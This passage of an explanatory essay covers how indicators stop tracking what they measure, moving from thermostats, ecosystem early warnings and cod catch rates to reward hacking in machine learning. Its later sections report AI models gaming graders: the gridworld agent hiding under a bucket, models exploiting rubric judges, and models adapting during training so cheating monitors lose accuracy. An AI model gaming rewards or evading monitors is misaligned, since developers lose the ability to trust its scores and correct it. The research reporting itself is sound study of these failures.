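In most of the cases so far, somebody gained from a reading that made the stock look better than it was. But an indicator can also stop carrying information when everyone is honest and competent. If people use a reading to control a system, and they control it well, the reading hardly moves, so it can't reveal much about the stock.

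### The thermostat

A good thermostat keeps a house at 20°C by making the boiler burn more gas on cold days and less on mild ones. Someone who recorded the outdoor temperature, gas use and indoor temperature over a winter would find that indoor temperature was unrelated to the other two, and might wrongly conclude that heating doesn't warm houses.

In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), the economist Milton Friedman compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a reasonably good one. The velocity of money, the speed at which it circulates, rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by 2003. The Federal Reserve offset both movements by holding money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity was rising and raising it to 7.5% while velocity was falling. Inflation stayed low and fairly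 stable, so a chart of inflation alone would have shown neither the swing in velocity nor the Fed's response to it.

Another economist, Nick Rowe, explained the statistical consequence with an example quoted by Washington Monthly, in which a driver adjusts the gas pedal to keep a steady speed over hills. If the driver does this correctly, speed has no correlation with the pedal or the hills. Rowe complains that econometricians who analyze such data are estimating the driver's forecasting errors, not the effect of the pedal.

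The algebra is short:

reading = disturbance + correction + noise.

Suppose the weather would make an unheated room's temperature vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The heating offsets a fraction *k* of each disturbance *d*, so the correction is −*kd* and the reading is (1 − *k*)*d* plus the thermometer's error.

| Share of the weather offset (*k*) | Variation in the room | Variation in the heating | Share of the reading's variance that is real |
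|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 0° | 99% |
| 50% | 5° | 5° | 96% |
| 90% | 1° | 9° | 50% |
| 100% | 0° | 10° | 0% |

At 90%, half the variance in the readings is thermometer error, although the thermometer is as accurate as ever. With no heating, the readings correlate almost perfectly with the room's true temperature, but the correlation falls to about 0.7 at 90% and to zero at 100%. A sound indicator can therefore fail a test of how well it tracks what it measures. In the model of forest districts, gaming made the readings less informative by adding variance that had nothing to do with the forest. Here they become less informative because the real variation shrinks while the error stays the same.

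The information about the weather is now in the correction, which here is the heating. With perfect control, the heating record matches the weather exactly, with the sign reversed. A real thermostat responds to the thermometer rather than the weather, so its heating record also contains some of the thermometer's errors, but it is still far more informative about the weather than a constant indoor temperature of 20°C.

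The correction can also reveal wear. Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and its boiler can supply up to 8 kilowatts. When it is 0°C outside, the boiler runs at 4 kilowatts to keep the rooms at 20°C. If the insulation deteriorates until the house loses 0.3 kilowatts per degree, the boiler has to run at 6 kilowatts to hold the same temperature. Before, it could keep the rooms at 20°C down to −20°C outside, but now it can do so only down to about −7°C. An owner who checks only the indoor thermometer won't notice the problem until the weather is colder than that.

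Honeybees regulate temperature too, and hold their hives near 35°C in summer. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from ten hives in northern Italy. In four of them, the temperature stayed stable at times between August and October while the colony weakened, as one would expect if fewer bees were doing the same heating.

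### Slow recovery as an early warning

Some ecosystems have a tipping point, beyond which a small further change abruptly shifts them into another state, such as from clear water to algae. The average of a reading may barely change before such a collapse, so ecologists have looked for warnings in how the reading fluctuates. As certain kinds of tipping point approach, the ecosystem takes longer to recover from each small shock. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the theory of this effect, called critical slowing down.

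In the simplest model, this year's deviation from normal is *a* times last year's, plus a new random shock. The fraction *a* is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's reading and the next. The variance of the readings is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². If *a* is 0.5, half of a shock is gone after a year, and the variance of the readings is 1.3 times that of the shocks. If *a* is 0.9, half of a shock takes between six and seven years to fade, and the ratio is 5.3. Autocorrelation and variance both rise as recovery slows, so these increases are the two standard warning signals.

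A diligent manager can cancel the rise in both variance and autocorrelation. Suppose *a*, the fraction of each deviation that carries over to the next year, rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as a lake weakens, and each year the manager removes just enough of the last deviation to keep the carryover at 0.5. The variance and autocorrelation of the readings then stay constant. But the manager removes a tenth of each deviation at first and four-tenths by the end, so the typical correction quadruples, and the lake is safe only as long as the manager can keep making these corrections.

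A drone experiment supports monitoring the controller's corrections. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues trimmed one propeller blade tip at a time and flew the drone on set courses. With 10% damage, it followed nearly the same path as an undamaged drone. It sometimes lost control at 15% damage in demanding conditions, and consistently did near 30%. The researchers measured the autocorrelation of rotor speed, which reflects what the controller is doing to keep the drone steady.

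Over 247 flights, the autocorrelation rose with damage. A rotor's typical value from a randomly chosen damaged flight is higher than one from a randomly chosen undamaged flight 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% at 15%. A single flight at 10% damage is therefore weak evidence. The method also requires a healthy drone for comparison, and the operator can't use it to determine how much more damage the drone can take.

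### What smoothing did to three model ecosystems

Besides hiding a warning, smoothing can make the ecosystem less safe. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) found this in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. They compared three established models with tipping points, each with and without a manager who reduced fluctuations over periods of a few years.

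In a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, a manager countered recent shocks by making small, brief changes in the phosphorus released from a sewage plant. Phosphorus in the water then varied less over periods shorter than about six years and more over longer ones. The lake left its clear-water state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without this management, because slow variation brings several bad years in a row, which are harder for a lake to absorb than one bad year between good ones.

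The second model was of a fish population. In one version the manager smoothed the environmental shocks, and in another the total catch. In both, the population collapsed at a harvest it would otherwise have survived. Smoothing the catch also slightly raised the average harvest, so the change in variation doesn't fully explain the collapse in that version.

In the third model, ranchers cut, burned or poisoned woody plants to keep the supply of grass steady for their cattle. Without smoothing, the grass declined gradually as the herd grew, then leveled off. With smoothing, it collapsed at a smaller herd size and woodland replaced it. When the ranchers instead reduced the slow fluctuations and tolerated larger short-term ones, grass stayed abundant at every herd size tested.

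Carpenter and colleagues compare this trade-off to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another. Under Bode's law, a theorem about linear control systems, the logarithm of the variance summed over all frequencies stays constant. Ecosystems are nonlinear, and no equally complete theory covers them. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that rising variance becomes less useful as a warning once managers control it. That follows from the theory, but they report only when the ecosystems collapsed and don't test how well anyone could have predicted it.

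### Tests of smoothing and of the warnings

Whether smoothing is dangerous depends on what the manager keeps steady. Suppose a fishery takes 200 tonnes from a stock of 1,000, or 20%. If the stock falls to 700 tonnes and the catch stays at 200, the fishery is taking 29% just when the stock needs less fishing. Holding the stock steady would require a smaller catch.

Holmgren, Norrström and colleagues (2014), in *A Concept of Bayesian Regulation in Fisheries Management*, simulated a harvest rule that aimed to leave a fixed number of fish. Over 10,000 simulated years, the standard deviation of the number left was under 5% of its average, compared with 26% in an unfished population. The number before the harvest also became steadier, though by less. So a manager can reduce variation over the long run too, by letting the catch rise and fall with good and bad years, which makes the catch the record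 to watch.

Many fisheries limit how much the catch quota can change from one year to the next. Goto, Filin and colleagues tested such limits in a model of Barents Sea cod built on 27 years of monitoring (*Tradeoffs of managing cod as a sustainable resource in fluctuating environments*, 2021). The limits slowed the response to changes in the stock, so fishing pressure no longer matched the number of cod. Average catches were higher in theory, but catches varied more over the long term and the risk of overfishing rose.

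The real Barents Sea stock did well under a policy that included such limits. Norway and Russia adopted it in the early 2000s, and by 2014 the quota had reached a million tonnes, the highest in over three decades. This success doesn't refute the model, because several unusually large generations of young cod helped and the policy also set a precautionary limit on fishing. But it shows that smoothing need not ruin a fishery that has other protections. Goto and colleagues cite evaluations of more than a dozen northeast Atlantic stocks, in which the same kind of limit variously reduced variation in the catch, increased it or made little difference.

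The warning signals have performed worse in nature than in models, so losing them matters less. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton in nine lakes. They classified only four of 18 series, two for each lake, as having passed the kind of tipping point that the theory describes. Most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. Gsell et al. (2016) had earlier tested indicators on five freshwater ecosystems and found warnings several years ahead in some cases, but different indicators seldom agreed.

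In the bee study, Proverbio and colleagues compared five mite-infested colonies that eventually collapsed with five treated colonies. They scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing colony as more endangered than a surviving one, so chance is 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 on daily data and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A simple decline in average temperature did best, with 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to rely on the exact figures. In their simulations of a colony, a lasting, statistically significant warning took about 1,600 days of data, and a year of data never gave one.

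Regulation by the bees may be part of the reason, but there are others. The mites may have spread faster than the theory allows, and the random variation in hive temperature was not the kind that the standard indicators assume. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, also point out that not every collapse comes with slowing down. Even when one does, the signal may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). In one of the models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, the signal appears only among juveniles, which fisheries often don't count. The absence of a warning is therefore poor evidence of safety, even in an ecosystem that nobody manages.

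### Catch rates and the northern cod

Fishing boats' daily catches provide a cheap indicator of the fish stock. This indicator, catch per unit of effort, is the amount caught divided by the work of catching it, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. If boats fished at random, half as many fish would mean half the catch per hour. But skippers are paid to find fish, so they go where fish are still plentiful, and the catch per hour can fall more slowly than the stock.

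Suppose 1,000 tonnes of fish are spread evenly over ten fishing grounds, and a boat catches a tonne an hour on each. The stock then falls to 300 tonnes, and the remaining fish gather on the three best grounds. The fleet follows them and still catches a tonne an hour, while a research vessel sampling all ten grounds would average 0.3 tonnes an hour. The skippers' search offsets the scarcity and keeps the catch rate steady, just as the boiler keeps the temperature steady in the heated house. The information about the decline is now in where the boats went and, if search time isn't counted as effort, in how long they searched.

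Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability, and they often describe it with a power law:

catch rate = *qN*^*b*,

where *N* is the size of the stock and *q* reflects how efficiently the boats catch fish. If *b* is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. If *b* is below 1, it falls more slowly than the stock does.

| Fall in the stock | Fall in catch rate, *b* = 0.7 | Fall in catch rate, *b* = 0.5 |
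|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 29% |
| 75% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 68% |

In *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compiled 297 series that paired commercial catch rates with research trawl surveys. They found strong evidence of hyperstability, in which catch rates fall more slowly than abundance. The exponent relating catch rate to abundance, *b*, averaged between 0.64 and 0.75 across the groups of fish they analyzed. If *b* is 0.7, a stock that has fallen to a tenth of its original size looks twice as large as it is when judged by catch rate.

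An analyst who knows *b* can undo the distortion. With *b* at 0.5, a catch rate at half its old level means a quarter of the fish are left. But *q* also changes. If better sonar doubles *q* while the stock falls by 75%, the catch rate doesn't change.

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador are the best-known case. After Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977 and took over most of the fishery from foreign fleets, officials expected the stock to recover. Canadian trawlers' catch rates rose, and government scientists used them, along with research surveys, to estimate how many cod there were. The estimates were much too high, and so were the quotas based on them. Scientists cut their estimates sharply in 1989, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

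Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found that the remaining cod had packed together and the trawlers had concentrated on them, so catch rates increased as the stock declined. This is worse than the power law allows, because with *q* fixed and *b* above zero, a smaller stock always means a lower catch rate. Inshore fishers, whose fixed traps couldn't follow the fish, had complained of poor catches since the mid-1980s. Their complaints were ambiguous at the time, because inshore catches also depend on how many cod swim toward the coast each summer.

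Catch rates were only one of several factors in the collapse, and researchers have disagreed about how much unusually cold water added to the damage from overfishing. But catch rates made the stock look healthier than it was during the years when lower quotas could have helped most.

### Telling good control from gaming

A second thermometer in the heated house would also read 20°C, because the room really is warm. In Xi'an, where officials stuffed cotton into an air monitor, neighboring stations gave different readings. If independent measurements confirm a reading but maintaining it takes more and more effort, the system is probably well controlled but wearing out.

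Catch rates are harder to judge, because a mismatch with an independent survey could mean either that skippers were following the fish or that they were falsifying their logbooks. Skippers look for dense schools whether or not anyone uses their catch rates to set quotas, so hyperstability should be present before such a rule exists and in fleets with nothing to gain from it. Falsification should start with the rule and be most common where a slightly better figure brings the most benefit, as it was among Chinese cities with days just over the blue-sky limit. Satellite tracking can also show whether the fleet has been crowding into a smaller area.

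When honest control has made an indicator less informative, it helps to record the corrections, such as the gas burned or the area fished, or to loosen control briefly and see what happens. Remedies for cheating don't help, because fining skippers for finding fish or auditing accurate logbooks would not improve the estimate of the stock. To loosen control, the owner of the house could switch off the boiler for an hour and time how fast the rooms cool. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* tests an ecological equivalent in simulations, in which small patches recovered more slowly from damage as harvesting approached the level that caused collapse. Results varied widely with the place and size of the disturbance, so a manager would need many such trials, on patches small enough that losing them would be acceptable.

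None of this prevents cosmetic actions. Tolerating more variation in the readings could make tampering harder to notice. A record of corrections is informative only while nobody has a reason to distort it. For example, a caretaker who gets a bonus for low gas use might turn the heating down or report less gas than the boiler burned.

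## Machine-learning systems trained on indicators of their own quality

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that received the highest rewards. For a language model, the action is usually an answer to a prompt, and the reward comes from an automatic test or another model's grade. A common method samples several answers to the same prompt and shifts the model toward those that scored above the group's average. If the model happens to try a cosmetic action that scores higher than real work, training makes that action more common, even if the model doesn't understand the grader or intend to fool it.

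The stock can be a resource in the program's environment, such as fish or stored energy, or it can be the model's own competence, which training can build up or erode and which carries over from one update to the next. Competence is easier to study than a natural stock such as a forest, because researchers can compute a more trusted score alongside the reward, keep that score out of training, and repeat the whole run with a different grader.

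### Tomatoes that look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds. Each gives the agent a reward and has a hidden performance score that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that appear watered. On one square, the agent has a bucket over its head, so it sees no dry tomatoes and collects the maximum reward at every step it stays there.

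The watered tomatoes correspond to the stock. If the agent waters all of them and then stays in the bucket, about half will be dry after 23 steps and about 95% after 100, but the reading does not change. Unlike the fleet's hatchery fish, the bucket takes no resources to keep using, so the highest-scoring policy does no further watering.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the task may look unfair, since the agent can't tell from the reward alone whether it has found the bucket or an ingenious sprinkler that waters every plant at once. They trained two standard algorithms of the time on their worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores wherever those differed from the reward.

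*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the same worlds to text and gave them to language models without further training. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but didn't describe the goal or the reward, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5-mini was trying to raise the visible reward.

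The researchers also trained smaller models on some of the other worlds. In one, a boat earns a reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its progress around the track. Two of the models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for sailing proper laps. This gap did not exist before training, so training on the reward produced it. However, the boat's track can't wear out, and nobody in this experiment trained a language model on the tomato world.

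### Shared resources with an accurate gauge

Two other benchmarks from 2026 do give language models a stock that can run out. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, four copies of a model draw on a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. Each copy has instructions to keep its own electricity supply going and can see the reserve's true level, health and capacity. The researchers judge each run by the reserve's true condition. In the harshest setting, the copies needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round, but the reserve could replace at most 9.17. On average, they drew it below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, although a plan the researchers calculated would have sustained it.

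In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. The agents can propose laws as computer code and vote on them. Rehm judges a community mainly by whether it lasts 12 rounds without any agent starving.

Neither benchmark rewards agents for a healthy reading on a gauge they can influence, so neither tests whether language-model agents would let a shared stock run down while keeping its indicator high. A test would need one group of agents rewarded according to a gauge they could affect and a second group rewarded according to the true level. The agents in the energy experiment overdrew the reserve even when they could see exactly how much was left, so without the second group, researchers could not tell how much of the loss came from rewarding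 agents on the gauge.

### Training past the peak

The evidence about competence is much better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model against one of the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

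They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the simplest version, they drew many answers and kept the one that the proxy rated highest. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the errors in the proxy overtake it. If α were 2 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 4 when *d* = 4 and would be gone by *d* = 8. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get before it turned. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and others later found the same rise and fall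 in methods that train on preference comparisons directly, without a reward model.

A model past its peak may still be better than it was before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a grader to see whether models end up better or worse than they started. They had an ordinary grading model give a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained an irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on following instructions and answering medical questions, with one bonus at a time.

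In six of the eight combinations, the model came to exploit the bonus. Its score with the bonus kept rising while its score without it leveled off or fell. The table shows results on a separate test of the skill each run was meant to improve.

| Training | Instruction following | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
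| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

All six exploited runs ended up performing worse than training without a bonus, and four ended up performing worse than the untrained model. In those four, training on a flawed indicator had reduced the competence the model already had.

A broader test would have missed some of this. The instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers in pairs. The untrained model scored 10.3, and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the exploited patterns happened to score well with the judge model too. A second grader doesn't measure competence independently if it rewards the same irrelevant features as the first.

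The flaws took from about 70 to nearly 480 training steps to show up. Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training. Ordinary improvement probably made such a feature more common, which gave the model more chances to collect the bonus. This pattern is only suggestive, since each task had just three exploited features.

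### A weak judge and a panel of three

Exploitation is easy to see when a grader's flaws are planted, but real graders have flaws that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied ordinary grading models using open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. A judge model marked each item as present or absent, and the reward was the present items' share of the total weight, so an answer marked as having items worth 6 points out of 10 received a reward of 0.6.

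The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 scientific ones. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks never affected training. Because the questions, answers and rubrics were identical, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's came from differences between the judges.

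Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Requiring unanimous rejection makes this a conservative measure of wrong credits.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
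| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge in medicine, about two-thirds of the model's latest apparent improvements were wrong. A developer who had checked that judge beforehand would have found that it agreed with the panel 83% of the time and wrongly credited only 10% of items. Those figures describe the model's answers before training, and training changed the answers.

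A rising share of wrong credits doesn't by itself prove exploitation, because the share would also rise if genuine improvements ran out while the judge kept making random mistakes at the same rate. But random mistakes would lower the score about as often as they raised it, and the weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, so mistakes in the model's favor must have been accumulating. The same pattern appeared in medicine during training of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the share of wrong credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

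About a third of the judges' mistakes came from giving full credit to answers that met only part of a requirement. Another third came from counting points that the answer only implied, and the rest came from accepting a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

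HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations, supports the panel's verdict. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint. Each combination of judge and field had only one training run, so the score could easily peak at a different step in a repeat.

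### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

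On a seven-point scale, the panel, rating without the rubric, scored completeness about 1.1 points higher after training. Its ratings fell by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance, 2.9 for conciseness and about 1 for overall quality. The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or checking whether a statement was true. During training, the share of inclusion items the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. If an answer gains a point for each of five listed facts and loses nothing for false statements, a model that isn't sure which facts are on the list does best by mentioning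 everything plausible. China's forest inventory has the same weakness because it counts plantations as forest.

Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation because they didn't rewrite the rubrics and retrain. The judgments without a rubric also came from language models, which have their own biases. But language-model judges tend to favor long answers, so a bias toward length can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones.

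The result also makes the HealthBench scores less reassuring. The model's score rose throughout training with the strong judge, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about 76% of their weight rewards answers for what they include. HealthBench was independent of the training judge's mistakes, but it shared the gap in the training rubrics. When the panel judged answers to HealthBench questions without the rubric, it again preferred the untrained model.

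A stronger judge still reduced the drop in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Indicators that failed without being scored

Because a scored indicator is vulnerable, developers often watch others that don't affect the reward, but some of these fail too. *Better Call Reward*, by Sahoo and Shenk (2026), trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward increased with the number of legal citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, regardless of whether the answer was right.

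Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2% after training, almost entirely because more responses gave no verdict. The share of responses ending with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 11%.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked regardless of whether it was right. The score was not part of the reward, but they built both from citations, jargon and length, so training on the reward raised the score anyway. Its average rose from 0.84 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. After training, almost every response scored about the same, so the diagnostic could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. The rise in the average could still have alerted a developer that the model's style was changing. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward it is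 supposed to check.

By their own account, this demonstration is narrower than it first appears. They scaled the three ingredients in a way that made the diagnostic measure almost nothing except length. The model was also limited to 256 tokens (words or word fragments) per response. By the end of training its responses reached that limit, and the instructions put the verdict last, so the limit may simply have cut the verdict off.

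It is therefore unclear whether the model lost any legal competence. Of the roughly 35 responses that contained a verdict, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training. On a smaller test set, only one of five was right. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would show whether it could still answer, but Sahoo and Shenk left that for later work. They also ran the training only once, on a single model.

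In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several indicators failed at once in a case where competence clearly declined. They studied self-evolution, in which a language model trains on questions and answers it generates. A questioner writes mathematics problems, and a solver answers each one several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct, and the solver earns a reward for each attempt that matches it. The scored indicator is therefore agreement with the majority, which can rise without the answers becoming more accurate.

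They ran this process for 15 rounds with a model of 4 billion parameters. On 500 problems with known answers, accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model was losing the ability to find correct solutions, not just choosing badly among those it could still find.

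Four common warning signals fluctuated from round to round without indicating the decline: the variance of the rewards, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next words, and two measures of how varied its text was.

The training method may explain two of these, although Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. An attempt earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't. If a share *p* of attempts agree, the variance of the rewards is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The questioner earns most for problems on which about half of the attempts agree, and the solver trains only on problems near that point. The process therefore keeps the variance near its maximum whether or not the solver is improving. It also penalizes near-duplicate questions, using the same word-overlap measure that underlies one of the text-variety signals. Both signals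 may have stayed steady because the training process held them steady, like the indoor temperature in the heated house.

A fifth signal did give a warning. After each round, the researchers trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. A difference near zero means that the next round adds little new. The difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, it fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping once it had stayed low for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the best result possible if the stopping round were chosen using the correct answers.

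Mahmoud and colleagues also found a useful signal that needs no outside judge. They collected the model's answers when it was shown the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to give those answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's requirements. Within each run, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. But the signal, like the panel's score, depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

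Neither signal was part of the reward when the researchers tested it as a warning. Wang, Li and colleagues later used their signal to give novel training examples more weight, which brings it partly into the optimization. Average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.5% with the stopping rule alone to 53.6% with the weighting added. They don't report whether the signal remained as good a warning when used this way.

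### Monitors used as penalties

A developer can also deliberately put a monitor into the reward by subtracting points whenever the monitor detects cheating. The model is then scored on the monitor's output and can adapt to it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such monitors, mainly on a set of programming problems with a loophole that let a model earn full marks without solving anything. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times in each setting, with different random orderings of the problems.

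Some of the monitors were language models that read the answer, and others were small classifiers that took the trained model's internal activity as input. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared them with simulated monitors built from the true labels, which gave the wrong verdict at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed the cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher, and they left the model at least as good at programming.

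A monitor whose accuracy stays steady can make cheating earn less than honest attempts, if it is accurate enough. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, so using the loophole earned 3.5. Suppose the monitor subtracts 3 points whenever it raises an alarm. If it is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. Honest attempts earn more than cheating when the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%.

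That calculation holds only if the monitor's accuracy stays the same during training. It does when the monitor's errors are random, because the model has no pattern to learn. But a real monitor's errors do have patterns, and training favors answers that fit them. In three runs with one language-model monitor, the monitor's accuracy dropped by 43%. Three other language models not used in training became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same runs. Replacing a compromised monitor with a different one may therefore help less than a developer would expect.

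Small or rare penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger and more frequent ones suppressed it more, but they also gave the model more information about the monitor and led to more evasion. When Wong and colleagues combined a double-weight penalty with one that varied in proportion to the monitor's suspicion, the model stopped producing correct programs in 40% of the runs. A small penalty had almost no effect here because the loophole still earned the most reward, whereas a small bonus did lead to a little repair at the software company.

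Discarding suspicious answers from the training data gives the model less to learn from than penalizing them. Discarding prevented the most worrying form of adaptation when the monitors were classifiers that read internal activity, though some cheating still got through. It brought no benefit with the language-model monitors.

More capable language models also made better monitors. The four that Wong and colleagues tested performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 12.7% of the test problems with the monitor that gave the worst result and 19.4% with the one that gave the best. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing monitors for how well they hold up during training and how little their errors overlap, as well as for their initial accuracy. They also recommend setting monitors to catch most of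 the cheating, even if this causes more false alarms.

The researchers tested these lessons on two other tasks. In a medical chat, where the loophole was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the improved monitors reduced the behavior to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, an improved language-model monitor eliminated the extra false claims that training had encouraged, but an improved classifier reduced them by only 9 percentage points. All of these experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. A larger model might adapt in more sophisticated ways, and a developer who doesn't know what the loophole is can't check whether a monitor still detects it.

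One of the researchers' most useful changes was to replace some of the hard programming problems with easier ones, which did not involve the monitor. Only 60% of unmonitored runs then ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hard set, and the cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Honest attempts succeed more often on easier problems, so they earn more reward. The same remedy for the software team is to make repair take less effort, so that it competes better with relabeling defects.

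## Keeping some indicators out of the score

Much of the best evidence that a scored indicator had stopped tracking its stock came from a second indicator outside the score. Satellite data revealed underreporting at Chinese air monitors, and a panel of outside judges found credit wrongly given in language model training. Researchers added these comparisons afterwards, but a designer can plan one from the start.

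### Setting up the comparison

The designer chooses a second indicator of the same stock and takes readings of both before scoring begins. The designer then keeps the second indicator out of the score and gives the optimizer no access to it. Someone compares how the two indicators change and acts if they diverge. The early readings matter because two indicators can differ for harmless reasons, and only a gap that appears after scoring begins is a warning.

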